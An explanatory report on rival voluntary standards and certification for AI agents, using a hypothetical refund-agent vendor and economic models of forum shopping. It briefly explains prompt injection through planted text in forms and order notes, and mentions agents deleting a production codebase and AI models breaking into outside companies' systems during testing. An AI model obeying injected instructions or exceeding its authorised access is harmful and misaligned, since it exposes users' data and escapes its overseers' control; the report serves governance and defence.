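# Competition among voluntary governance standards for AI agents and the risk of a race to the bottom

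## How voluntary standards for AI agents work and how rivalry could weaken them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools to pursue a goal, with limited step-by-step human direction. For example, an agent handling a shop's refunds can look up an order, decide whether the customer qualifies and send the money. Vendors now sell agents that write software, answer customers and operate websites. Several private and public bodies publish voluntary standards for agents, which are sets of requirements that no law obliges a firm to meet. The body that writes and owns a standard is its sponsor. Some sponsors also sell insurance, audits, payment services or agent platforms, so they have a commercial interest in which standard vendors adopt. A vendor may prefer the standard that is easiest to meet or the one its customers trust most, which may not be the same.

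The term "agent" has no agreed definition, as Mohanty (2026) found in *Governing AI Agents*. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US federal standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus software that equips it with tools. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, declined to choose a definition and used working tests for the 30 products they catalogued. A product had to handle loosely specified tasks, make at least three tool calls on its own, and have permission to change things on a computer as well as read them. The lack of an agreed definition matters when a vendor has to tell an auditor which of its products are agents.

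### The harms that agent standards address

An agent can cause harm directly, as Staufer and colleagues point out, whereas a chatbot's bad advice usually causes harm only if a person acts on it. Four kinds of harm recur in standards for agents.

The most obvious harm is an unauthorized action, such as issuing a refund nobody approved or deleting a file. One executive told Mohanty of agents that erroneously deleted a company's entire production codebase. Another interviewee noted that the risk grows with the number of steps in a task, since an early mistake affects every later step. Data leaks are a second harm, and they often result from a third, manipulated instructions. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or a form, and the model treats it as a command. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports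 that the firm Capsule Security found such flaws in business agents from Microsoft and Salesforce. Attackers could use public forms to extract sensitive company data until both companies issued patches.

The fourth, less dramatic harm is that nobody can work out what went wrong or who was responsible if an agent keeps no usable record of what it did. According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a review of the replies to NIST's notice, several organizations told the agency that standards for logging and observing agents are underdeveloped.

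An incident at Meta in the spring of 2026 shows how ordinary the failure can be. Instagram had an AI-assisted support tool that could email password reset links to people locked out of their accounts. Meta wrote in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general, that the system had failed to check whether the address a person gave was the one on file. An attacker could therefore request someone else's link, reset the password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication. Meta discovered the problem on May 31 and disabled the tool the same day. By then the attacks had been going on for about six weeks, according to a Maine filing cited in this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026). Meta notified at least 20,225 people. The hijacked accounts reportedly included those of the Obama White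 House and the retailer Sephora, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*.

Meta maintained that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug lay in "a separate code path." This distinction matters for audits because an auditor who tested only the conversation with the AI model, and not the recovery system behind it, could have passed the tool in good faith, and users could still have lost their accounts.

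### Conduct, compatibility and enforcement

This is a problem for conduct standards, which set out how safely or responsibly a product or firm must behave. Compatibility standards instead let products from different makers work together. One example is the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to outside tools, which Staufer and colleagues found was supported by 20 of their 30 agents. A vendor that implements a compatibility standard badly usually finds out soon, because its product fails to connect. But if it falls short of a conduct standard, neither the vendor nor its customers may notice for months, so somebody needs to check.

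Certification is a formal statement, usually by a body other than the vendor, that a product or firm meets a standard. An auditor is the person or firm that gathers and checks the evidence. Accreditation is an oversight body's approval of an auditor or certifier. Separate organizations often do these jobs. ISO, the international standards organization, writes standards but leaves certification to outside certifiers. It advises firms to evaluate several certifiers before choosing one, and notes that accreditation is not compulsory.

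How stringent a standard is depends on both its written requirements and how strictly anyone checks them. Two vendors can hold certificates to the same written standard after very different examinations.

Certificates for general security and management are common among agent vendors, but tests of the agents themselves are less common. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 agents and found at least one documented compliance standard for 25 of them, but documented third-party testing for only 3. They relied on public information as of the end of 2025, so some vendors may have run tests that they did not publish.

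### One vendor's route to a certificate

Deskhand, a hypothetical small company, sells a customer-service agent to retailers. The agent reads shoppers' messages, looks up orders, changes delivery addresses and issues refunds of up to $200. A large retail chain is interested, but its security department wants evidence that the agent is safe. This worry is common. Respondents to NIST's notice widely agreed that security concerns hold back the adoption of agents, according to *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026).

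Deskhand first has to choose a standard. It could seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how a company manages its AI. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, this involves a two-stage audit, a certificate valid for three years and a check-up every year. Or it could choose a standard aimed at agents, such as AIUC-1, whose sponsor also sells insurance. Unless the retailer insists on a particular standard, Deskhand makes the choice, and it pays for the certification. Choosing the body most likely to approve on easy terms is called forum shopping. At this stage, the sponsor is the party that could be lenient, by writing requirements that a vendor can meet on paper. The security executive Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, warns buyers that documentation alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's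 requirements on safety and society.

The next step is scoping, which determines what the auditor will examine. Schellman, an audit firm that works with AIUC-1, says companies typically start with their highest-risk agents, those that have the most autonomy, handle the most sensitive data or would have the worst consequences if they failed. Deskhand has a reason to do the opposite. It could submit the version of its agent that only answers questions and leave out the one that pays refunds. Zeltser observes that AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides what counts as one, which one to certify, and which tools and data flows to include. The vendor also pays for whatever it includes, which gives it another reason to keep the scope small. An auditor who wants an easy engagement can accept a vague description.

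Deskhand then hires an auditor and hands over its policies, technical documents, records of earlier tests, and logs as evidence. The logs matter because they show what the agent did, whereas policies show only what the company intended. AIUC-1, for example, requires vendors to keep records of an agent's actions and outputs to support investigations and audits, according to *What is AIUC-1*, a guide by the consultancy CompliancePoint.

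Deskhand pays the firm that examines it at this step, a potential conflict of interest that the certification industry openly acknowledges. ACCREDIA (2019), Italy's accreditation body, cites a clause in the international rules for certifiers that treats income from clients as a potential threat to impartiality. ACCREDIA allows a certifier to depend on one important client if it manages the risk, but prohibits it from selling advice on the kind of management system it certifies.

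The auditor also controls how hard it looks. The same international rules tell the certifier to "determine the time needed to plan and accomplish a complete and effective audit" for each client, as European Accreditation (2018), the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, quotes them. Somebody had asked the association whether those rules should say more about preparation, because in practice certifiers left it out of the audit time and it came out of the auditors' personal time. An auditor who trims a day from Deskhand's audit can charge less or earn more, and the certificate will look the same. (These rules apply to certifiers of management systems. A sponsor of an agent standard may write its own.)

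Agent standards differ most from older audits in their testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. *AIUC-1 Certification*, from Fin, a company that sells a customer-service agent, lists the usual risks for such agents: leaked data, invented answers, prompt injection, unsafe tool calls, harmful outputs and failure to pass a case to a human. For Deskhand, a tester might pose as a shopper and ask for another customer's address, or hide an instruction to issue a refund inside an order note. Deskhand pays for the tests, directly or through its certification fee. Who runs them depends on the standard; under AIUC-1, the sponsor does, while the auditor collects evidence and writes the report. Whoever runs the tests decides how many attacks to try and how clever to make them, and could make the tests easier by using fewer or simpler attacks.

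If the agent passes the audit, the certifier issues a certificate. Schellman estimates that the AIUC-1 process takes about four to eight weeks for most organizations. Deskhand shows the certificate to the retailer, which can accept it or examine the audit behind it. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest test results. These checks take staff time, and a purchasing manager who wants to close the deal may skip them. Shoppers have no say at any step, even though the agent handles their addresses and money.

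### Four places where a standard can weaken

In Deskhand's story, a standard can lose force through its written requirements, the scope that the vendor picks or the auditor's effort. It can also lose force after certification, through the certifier's response to violations. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2015), the full set of rules for certifiers of management systems, covers suspending a certificate, withdrawing it or reducing its scope. A certifier that uses those powers punishes a paying client, which may be able to switch to another certifier.

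The Instagram case shows how the four differ. Suppose a tool like Meta's had been certified. The standard might not have required a check that a reset link goes to the account's owner, which would be a weakness in the text. If it had required one, the vendor might have left the recovery system out of scope. If the system had been in scope, the tester might not have tried entering a stranger's email address. Once the attacks came to light, the certifier might have suspended the certificate until the vendor fixed the fault, or it might have accepted a letter of explanation and taken no further action.

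Outsiders can see some of these weaknesses much more easily than others. Anyone can compare two standards if the sponsors publish them, and a buyer can check the scope if the report states it. The auditor's effort is very hard to judge from outside, and nobody can respond to a violation until somebody notices it. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, make this last point about the companies that build the most capable models. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside companies during testing months earlier. It discovered this only when it reviewed its records after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. Freedman and Hadfield are not neutral, since they advocate licensed outside verifiers, but certifiers face the same difficulty because they cannot act on a breach that no one has reported.

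Because the four places are not equally visible, a standard can also get stricter in one while it weakens in another. A sponsor under pressure to look serious could add requirements every year while its auditors, competing on price, spent less time on each one. Anyone who compared only the documents would conclude that the standard was getting stricter.

### What rivalry could do

Sponsors compete to get vendors to adopt their standards, and auditors compete to win the same vendors as clients.

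In a race to the bottom, standards bodies or auditors lower their demands to win or keep clients. Suppose a competitor of Deskhand gets its certificate from a quick, undemanding auditor, and the retailer treats the two certificates as equal. Deskhand has then paid extra for a stricter audit that gave it no advantage, so it has good reason to switch auditors next year. To keep the account, its current auditor would have to lower its demands.

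Ratcheting up is the opposite process, in which rivalry or outside pressure makes standards stricter over time. The retailer might start reading the reports and reject thin ones. A scandal might embarrass everyone who holds a lenient certificate. Or a gatekeeper, meaning a firm or body that controls access to a market, might require anyone entering it to meet a strict standard. A big enough retailer, an insurer or the owner of a platform on which agents run could do this alone.

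The remaining possibility is convergence, in which rival standards become alike, merge or accept each other's certificates. Sponsors can make this easier with a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one standard to those of another. Convergence would spare Deskhand from paying for overlapping audits. The common standard could still be strict or lax, depending on what the sponsors agree on. A legal minimum, a set of requirements that every private standard and certifier must meet, would limit how lax it could be.

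Will competition among the sponsors and auditors of agent standards weaken those standards, raise them or make them converge? And what would let a strict standard keep its clients when an easier one is available?

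## The agent standards on offer in 2026 compared

Besides ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, a company like Deskhand that sells agents can, in late 2026, turn to government frameworks, lists of common attacks, a technical format for recording what an agent did, and consortia that have announced standards but not yet written them. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025), a report funded by Google.org, describes firms that don't know which AI standards to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. Six efforts of different kinds show why the choice is confusing.

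### Six efforts and their sponsors

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, before agents were a common product. It applies to all kinds of AI and requires a company to set a policy, assess risks, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists controls, and the company may omit any of them if it justifies the omission in writing.

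NIST's work is mostly still in draft. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 17, 2026, sets out three lines of work: helping industry write agent standards, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agent security and identity. It mentions no certification. Earlier that month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, had proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the summary of a talk scheduled for November 10, which still describes the project as planned. Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, continued the work with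 a blog post in late October. Security controls for agents are no further along. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page updated on October 20, lists controls for single agents and for groups of agents only as proposed. ("Super Intelligence" is the term that a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to use for AI.)

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It offers organizations that deploy agents voluntary guidance on limiting what an agent can access, keeping people accountable for it, testing and monitoring it, and informing its users.

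OWASP, a nonprofit whose volunteers write guidance on software security, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list names ten risks, including hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory, and suggests defenses against each.

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a format for evidence. *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) describes a signed record that links the software an agent ran, the policies applied to it, the class of data involved and the tools it used. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing (hardware-protected processing that even the cloud operator can't read), developed TRACE with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation took over its governance in August. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose founding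 sponsors include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, will handle the technical work.

The newest of the six is the AI Trust and Security Consortium, which launched on August 11. Trust3 AI's *AI Trust and Security Consortium (AITSC) Launches to Set Peer-Defined Standards* (2026) calls it independent and peer-governed, although Trust3 AI sells AI governance software. According to the consultancy Enterprise DNA (2026), membership is limited to 50 security and technology leaders, who will write reference architectures, sets of controls and governance models for company boards. The consortium had published none of these at launch. Enterprise DNA describes the consortium as a body of practitioners, "not vendors with products to sell," but one of its three named founders started a data security firm.

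| Effort | Sponsor | What it governs | Certificate available? | Who checks | Who pays | Sponsor's commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | How a company manages AI | Yes | Outside certifiers | The company seeking the certificate | Sales of the text; some national member bodies also sell certification |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | NIST | Agent security, identity and protocols | No | Nobody | US government funds the drafting | None directly; part of its mission is US industrial leadership |
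| Framework for Agentic AI | Singapore's media and technology authority | How organizations deploy agents | No | The organization itself | Public funds for drafting; the organization for its own tests | None directly; the authority also promotes the local technology industry |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP | Security risks of agents | No | The developer or anyone it hires | Volunteers and sponsors for drafting; the developer for tests | Income from members, sponsors and events |
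| TRACE | Linux Foundation; OPAQUE contributed it | Evidence of what an agent ran | No | Anyone able to verify a record | The agent's operator | OPAQUE, AMD and Intel sell technology that can produce the records |
| AI Trust and Security Consortium | Its members; Trust3 AI announced it | Company-wide AI governance | None announced | Nobody yet | Not announced | Trust3 AI sells governance software |

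Commercial interests sometimes favor strict standards. OPAQUE and the chipmakers gain if buyers insist on hardware-backed evidence, so they have reason to want a demanding standard, at least where their own products meet it. Certifiers under ISO/IEC 42001 compete for clients, which gives them an incentive to be lenient.

### Human approval, records and outside tests

Singapore's framework is the most specific of the six on human approval. It calls for organizations to define checkpoints where a person must approve an action before the agent takes it, especially high-stakes or irreversible actions such as deleting data or making a payment. It also recommends checking whether the reviewers are effective, since people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them. OWASP gives similar but narrower advice, recommending human confirmation as a defense against particular threats, for instance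 before an agent uses a tool to delete or transfer something.

Neither document sets a threshold for high stakes. Deskhand's agent can refund up to $200, and Deskhand could decide that only refunds above $200 are high-stakes. Then no person would have to approve any of the agent's refunds, and Deskhand could still claim to follow the framework.

ISO/IEC 42001 is weaker on this point. It requires a company to define and document its processes for using AI responsibly, and the accompanying guidance mentions human reviewers who can override a system. A company could satisfy the standard by having reviewers check a sample of refunds the following week. TRACE can record which policy applied to an agent, including one that requires approval, but a company with no such policy can produce an equally valid record.

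The standards rank differently on record-keeping. Under ISO/IEC 42001's control on event logs, the company decides when to keep logs, at a minimum whenever the system is in use, and largely decides what they contain. Singapore's framework recommends logging and monitoring after deployment, with priority for riskier activities. OWASP goes further and recommends logs of every tool call that nobody can alter afterward. TRACE is the strictest about the form of the record, because the hardware helps authenticate it and a buyer can verify it without trusting the vendor. Decipher's *Linux Foundation Backs New TRACE AI Security Standard* (2026) reports OPAQUE's argument for this approach, which is that written policies can't prove which controls stayed in force while an agent ran. OPAQUE pointed to an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing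 AI models, during a security evaluation.

The federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA also address evidence in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices include monitoring agents for unexpected activity, securing the monitors, and collecting and retaining evidence. They also include notifying the government and sharing information publicly, which would help with breaches that no certifier hears about. The document is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks. It may also apply to companies that deploy such agents, but Deskhand's refund agent does not closely fit that description.

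A verified record also has limits. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes integrity from truthfulness. A cryptographic signature can prove that nobody changed a reported value, but not that the test behind it was fair. The paper covers documentation for AI systems in general, but the same applies to an agent's records. Even if Instagram's support tool had produced a perfect record of the approved software running under the approved policy, the missing email check would have let attackers take over accounts.

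None of the six requires outsiders to test the agent by attacking it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier is an outsider but audits the management system, and the company defines its own measures for verifying each AI system. Singapore's framework calls for tests before deployment but lets the organization choose the testers. OWASP recommends adversarial tests that an internal team could run. NIST's general catalogue of security controls includes penetration tests by independent teams, but the agency has not yet decided which controls to recommend for agents. AIUC-1, whose sponsor runs its own tests, is meant to fill this gap.

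The only one of the six that offers a certificate has the least specific text on human approval, and nobody checks compliance with the two that give the clearest advice. A retailer that asks Deskhand for a certificate will get evidence of orderly management, but if it asks whether Deskhand follows Singapore's framework, it will have to rely on Deskhand's own statement.

### Where the documents complement each other

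Most of these documents serve different purposes. Deskhand could use OWASP's list to work out how someone might attack its agent, Singapore's framework to decide which refunds need a person's approval, TRACE to record what the agent ran, and ISO/IEC 42001 to organize the work and earn a certificate. TRACE most clearly complements the others. Decipher reports that TRACE's developers combined six existing standards into a common layer of evidence instead of writing another security framework.

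The overlap is greater among documents that list what a company should do. The AI Trust and Security Consortium plans to write controls that security teams can implement and audit, and NIST plans controls for agents. The Open Secure AI Alliance introduced its own set, the SAFE guidelines, in August (Kerravala, 2026, *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat*). If all three efforts succeed, they will compete for the same security teams' time.

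Buyers can also make complementary standards compete. Suppose the retailer asks only, "Which AI governance framework do you follow?" Deskhand can name any of them, so it has reason to name the cheapest to follow. A race to the bottom requires buyers to treat standards as interchangeable, and buyers who ask such a vague question do so even if the standards' sponsors never intended it.

### How crowded the field is

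The six are a small sample. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) analyzed 517 entries in the AI Standards Hub, a database run by the Alan Turing Institute, and used the database's own categories to count them by domain, topic, type and issuing body. ISO/IEC, the engineers' association IEEE and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's digital agency, each issued more than 50. The entries ranged from terminology to test methods, and from telecoms to healthcare.

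Schiff notes that the database has fewer distinct standards than entries because it lists some successive versions separately. The database also lacks data on some early drafts. Faveri and colleagues cite Faveri and Marchant's broader dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects. The total therefore depends heavily on what counts as an AI standard.

These counts measure how crowded the field is, but they don't show whether any standard became weaker because another one appeared. Schiff also didn't grade the texts for stringency, and his case that crowding is harmful rests on argument and examples. For example, IEEE alone has more than a dozen projects in its 7000 series on AI ethics, some of which overlap, and it offers no tool for choosing among them. Each standard also refers to others, which refer to still others, and Schiff thinks many organizations probably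 don't follow the whole chain.

Schiff argues that a hurried company may pick the simplest standard, the most popular one, or the one with the most legal force. None of these is necessarily the best. He adds that companies and even auditors may have incentives to prefer lower and simpler standards. He considers this shortsighted, because a certificate that everyone can get no longer separates good performers from bad ones.

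That last argument works only if buyers learn that careless vendors also hold the lenient certificate, and a vendor with one may have closed its sale before they do.

### Signs of convergence

In April 2026, OWASP, NIST, the Coalition for Secure AI and four other organizations formed MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination). SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026), an announcement by one of the founders, says that a practitioner can open ten documents from respected bodies and find ten definitions of "AI risk." The members plan to agree on basic terms and share their roadmaps. One participant, Rob van der Veer, said the job was "not to build another framework." OWASP's AI Exchange contributed a taxonomy that links related terms and controls across the participating standards.

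Other groups kept creating standards after MOSAIC formed. The SAFE guidelines and the AI Trust and Security Consortium both arrived four months later, in August. In October EC-Council (2026), which sells cybersecurity training and certificates, released the second version of its AI framework. MOSAIC is open to new members but cannot stop anyone from starting a new standard. ISO and Singapore's authority were not among its founders.

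Shared lists of threats may do more than shared definitions. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, intended to inform other standards, with comments open until December 18. A common list makes it easier for buyers to notice when a standard has no control for a listed attack and to ask about it. The standard's sponsor may then add a control, though it could be a vague one that requires little.

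The ITU is at an earlier stage. On July 9 it launched an initiative to keep agents identifiable, accountable and under meaningful human control, to be carried out through a focus group. *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the ITU uses focus groups to gather experts before any formal standard exists. The group might eventually produce an international counterpart to NIST's identity work or a competing approach. For now, its launch shows that the ITU and NIST are worried about the same problem, which is a weak form of convergence.

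### What a crosswalk changes

Crosswalks, which are tables that match one standard to another, are the most developed tool for bringing AI standards together. According to Schiff, NIST has published crosswalks between its general AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act, the OECD's AI principles and several national frameworks, including Singapore's earlier framework for AI in general. EC-Council offered its own crosswalks free to every government, regulator and standards body.

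If two standards both require a list of the company's AI systems, Deskhand can save work by preparing the list once and using it for both. Problems arise when the requirements cover the same subject but differ in strength.

A crosswalk table might have a "human oversight" row that pairs Singapore's advice to have a person approve irreversible actions in advance with the ISO/IEC 42001 requirement to document processes for responsible use. The table shows a match because both cells are filled. Deskhand already holds the ISO certificate, and its sales team accurately tells the retailer that its controls "map to" Singapore's framework, even though its agent still sends refunds that nobody has approved.

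The crosswalk in this example changed neither standard, but it gave the weaker one some of the other's reputation. Sponsors, especially new ones, have an incentive to count matches generously, because a long list of matches to a respected standard makes an unknown one look established.

A better table would grade each match as full, partial or missing, and state what a company would still have to do to meet the stricter requirement. Schiff suggests something close to this for mutual recognition, where one body accepts another's certificates. Even if two standards only partly agree, he writes, the bodies could identify which parts a company has met and which remain. In such a table, the "human oversight" row would show that Deskhand needs to add an approval step. The retailer could then demand that step, and Deskhand could add it without starting a second certification from scratch.

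A crosswalk can help strengthen a weak standard if it shows the gaps and someone with bargaining power insists on closing them. A crosswalk that lists only the matches is more likely to make the weaker standard look equal to the stronger one. Mutual recognition carries a greater risk of this, because a company could get certified by the more lenient body and use that certificate everywhere.

### The case for a common format

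Wasi and colleagues propose giving every AI system a file in a common format. The file, which they compare to a nutrition label, would state the system's purpose, known limitations and data sources, along with measures of bias and energy use. Software could read it and compare systems automatically. Each government would keep its own legal thresholds and apply them to the same file. They base the proposal on the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components, which became a de facto requirement in the United States through an executive order and government purchasing rules.

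Critics worry that standards lag behind the technology and lock in poor designs. Wasi and colleagues reply that the lack of a common standard also harms companies, which must cope with fragmented requirements. They propose major versions every few years with add-on modules in between, and concede that updating too often would overburden companies. For agents, most updates would have to come through the modules, because OWASP's list, Singapore's framework, TRACE and NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks all appeared within a single year.

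The other objection is that standards favor large firms, which can handle the paperwork. Wasi and colleagues respond that small firms already suffer more from having to satisfy several incompatible regimes. This is persuasive if the common file replaces other documents. If the retailer still wants an ISO certificate and a completed questionnaire as well as the file, Deskhand has one more document to prepare.

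They also expect some developers to tune their systems to the reported measures without making them safer. They propose requiring developers to explain which measures they chose, revoking certificates when live results diverge from the certified ones, and letting outsiders spot-check running systems. These would be demanding rules for agents, but a file format doesn't provide outside inspectors or the money to pay them. The measures would also need to change, because figures for bias and energy use would not show that an agent sends refunds to the wrong person.

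Like a crosswalk between standards, a common file format for agents would make differences easier to see without setting a minimum. Software bills of materials spread because a very large customer began to require them. The agent format would need a similarly large customer to require it, and that customer would still have to decide which answers were good enough.

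## What economic models predict when standards compete

Deskhand would like a certificate that is easy to get. But the certificate is worthless if the retailer doesn't believe it. The economists Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, studied how a seller handles this trade-off when several certifiers are available. (They call the owner of the product its "sponsor." In the case of agents that is the vendor, not the body that owns a standard.)

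### The friendliest certifier that buyers still believe

The model has three stages. The vendor picks a certifier, knowing that some certifiers care more about the vendor's profit and others more about the buyers. The certifier studies the product and endorses it or refuses, sometimes after demanding changes. Then the buyers decide whether to adopt the product.

Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, restate the model in a simple form. A buyer's benefit is *a* + *b* + *c*. Here *a* is how good the product looks to everyone at the start, *b* is its hidden quality, and *c* is whatever the vendor concedes to buyers, such as a lower price. Neither the vendor nor the buyers know *b*, but the certifier learns it. The certifier endorses the product if

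*a* + *b* + *c* + *απ* ≥ 0,

where *π* is the vendor's profit and *α* is the weight that the certifier gives to it. If *α* is zero, the certifier endorses only products that benefit buyers. A friendlier certifier, with a higher *α*, also endorses some products that buyers would be better off without.

Buyers know how friendly each certifier is, but they can't see *b*. They learn from an endorsement only that *b* is above that certifier's cutoff. They adopt the product if the average product above the cutoff would benefit them.

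As an invented example, suppose that hidden quality is equally likely to fall anywhere from −10 to 10, that not buying is worth 0, and that Deskhand's agent looks slightly unattractive, with an *a* of −2. Without a certificate, buyers expect to lose 2 and refuse. Now suppose that Deskhand goes to a certifier that endorses anything with a hidden quality above −6, which gives it an 80% chance of approval. The average endorsed product has a hidden quality of 2, so buyers expect to break even, which is just enough for them to adopt.

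A more lenient certifier with a cutoff of −8 would raise Deskhand's chance of passing to 90%, but buyers would then expect a loss and ignore the endorsement. A stricter certifier with a cutoff of 2 would easily convince buyers, but Deskhand would have only a 40% chance of passing. Deskhand therefore does best with the most lenient certifier that buyers still believe.

If the agent looks worse, with an *a* of −6, buyers need an average hidden quality of 6, so only the tough certifier's approval will persuade them. Deskhand could also make a concession, such as a price cut worth 2 to buyers. It could then use a certifier with a cutoff of −2, which would raise its chance of approval from 40% to 60%. Lerner and Tirole's main result is that a weaker product needs a tougher certifier and bigger concessions.

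So the model doesn't predict a race all the way to the bottom, because certifiers can compete for vendors by being lenient only until buyers stop believing them. But this limit protects buyers only on average. In the first example, buyers lose whenever hidden quality is below 2, which is the case for half of the products that pass. They still buy because the good products make up for the bad ones on average. A vendor with an excellent reputation can also use a very lenient certifier, so having a famous client is not evidence that a certifier is strict.

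Lerner and Tirole find that regulation can't improve on private choices when a product is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation makes things worse when a product is attractive. But in their basic model, the people who decide whether to adopt a product are the ones who gain or lose from it. The retailer would decide whether to adopt Deskhand's agent, but shoppers would bear much of the harm if it leaked their addresses.

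A vendor refused by one certifier may also apply to another. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2008) identifies conditions under which sellers apply first to a demanding certifier that keeps refusals secret, then to a less demanding one if they are turned down. If Deskhand did this, the retailer would see the lenient certificate but not the earlier refusal.

### A test on 59 standards bodies

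Chiao and colleagues tested the model on 59 organizations that set technical standards, nearly all of them in electronics, telecommunications and information technology. They scored each from 0 to 4 on how much it favored the companies that proposed technologies to it. An organization got one point each for being a special interest group, having only corporate members, deciding by majority vote instead of consensus or a supermajority, and having started after 1995. They scored concessions separately, based on whether the organization required companies to license their patents, free or on reasonable terms, to anyone using the standard, and whether it required them to submit to a formal process for resolving disputes.

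Friendlier organizations demanded less, with a correlation of −0.53 between the two scores, which is strong for data of this kind. Organizations that required binding dispute resolution averaged 0.4 on the friendliness score, compared with 1.6 for the rest, but only about five organizations (9% of the sample) had such a rule.

The prediction that stronger products go to friendlier certifiers got weaker support. Chiao and colleagues could not measure the strength of each proposal, so they used the maturity of standards in the same technical field as a substitute. Organizations in mature fields averaged 1.7 on friendliness and those in less mature fields 1.1, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Chiao and colleagues write that a regression confirmed the result, but the coefficient in their table has the opposite sign.

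The study also found, as a side result, that organizations with more rivals did not demand significantly fewer concessions. Companies had plenty of alternatives, since the average organization had about 14 others in its subfield. This is mildly reassuring about whether crowding weakens standards, but the study compared organizations at a single point in time, so it can't show whether any of them had relaxed its rules when a rival appeared. The concessions also concern patents, and companies that use a standard have good reason to read patent terms carefully, while retailers may pay less attention to how an auditor tested an agent.

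The link between friendliness to vendors and low demands was also stronger in crowded subfields than in sparse ones. This is consistent with the theory. When there are only a few certifiers, a friendly one may have to demand a lot from weak vendors so that buyers believe it, while a strict one may go easy on strong vendors to attract them. Certification for agents is still closer to the sparse case, since few current agent standards offer a certificate. A sponsor's closeness to vendors may therefore be a poor guide to how much its rules demand.

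### How a lenient label can undo the work of a strict one

Lerner and Tirole treat each certifier's attitude as fixed. In *Competing Environmental Labels* (2014), Fischer and Lyon let two sponsors, an environmental nongovernmental organization (NGO) and an industry trade association, choose how strict to be. Fischer and Lyon had in mind the rival timber labels FSC, founded by environmental groups, and SFI, founded by the industry.

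The assumptions favor labels, since every label is accurate and buyers understand exactly what it means. Buyers will pay more for a stricter label, although each extra unit of strictness adds less to the price than the one before. Meeting a standard of strictness *s* costs a firm *θs*, where *θ* is low for firms that can improve cheaply. The NGO wants the largest total environmental improvement, the trade association wants the largest total profit, and each may offer only one standard.

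Even when an NGO works alone, raising its standard makes the firms that stay improve more but causes others to drop out. Fischer and Lyon (2008), in an early draft of the paper, give an example in which the NGO sets its standard at 1 and half of the firms join, for a total improvement of 1/2. The trade association, working alone, would choose a standard of 2/3. Two-thirds of the firms would join, for a slightly smaller total of 4/9.

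When both labels exist, the firms with the lowest costs choose the NGO's, those with intermediate costs choose the industry's, and the rest choose neither. The industry label helps the environment by attracting some firms that had no label, but harms it by drawing others away from the stricter NGO label. The trade association also sets a weaker standard than it would alone, because the NGO has already taken the low-cost firms, which would have profited from a stricter industry label.

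In one of the 2014 paper's worked examples, costs are spread evenly across firms. When the NGO's label is the only one, its standard is 9 and 15.6% of firms adopt it. After the industry label arrives, the NGO keeps its standard at 9, but its share falls to 8.4%, while 42.3% of firms adopt the industry label, which has a standard of about 1.5. Total improvement stays the same because, with an even spread of costs, the benefit from the new firms exactly offsets the loss from the firms that switched.

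Other cost patterns can lead to different outcomes. Fischer and Lyon simulated many of them, and the trade association weakened its standard in every simulation. The NGO sometimes tightened its standard and sometimes loosened it. When it loosened its standard, total improvement was always lower than the NGO would have achieved alone, but when it tightened, the total could be higher or lower.

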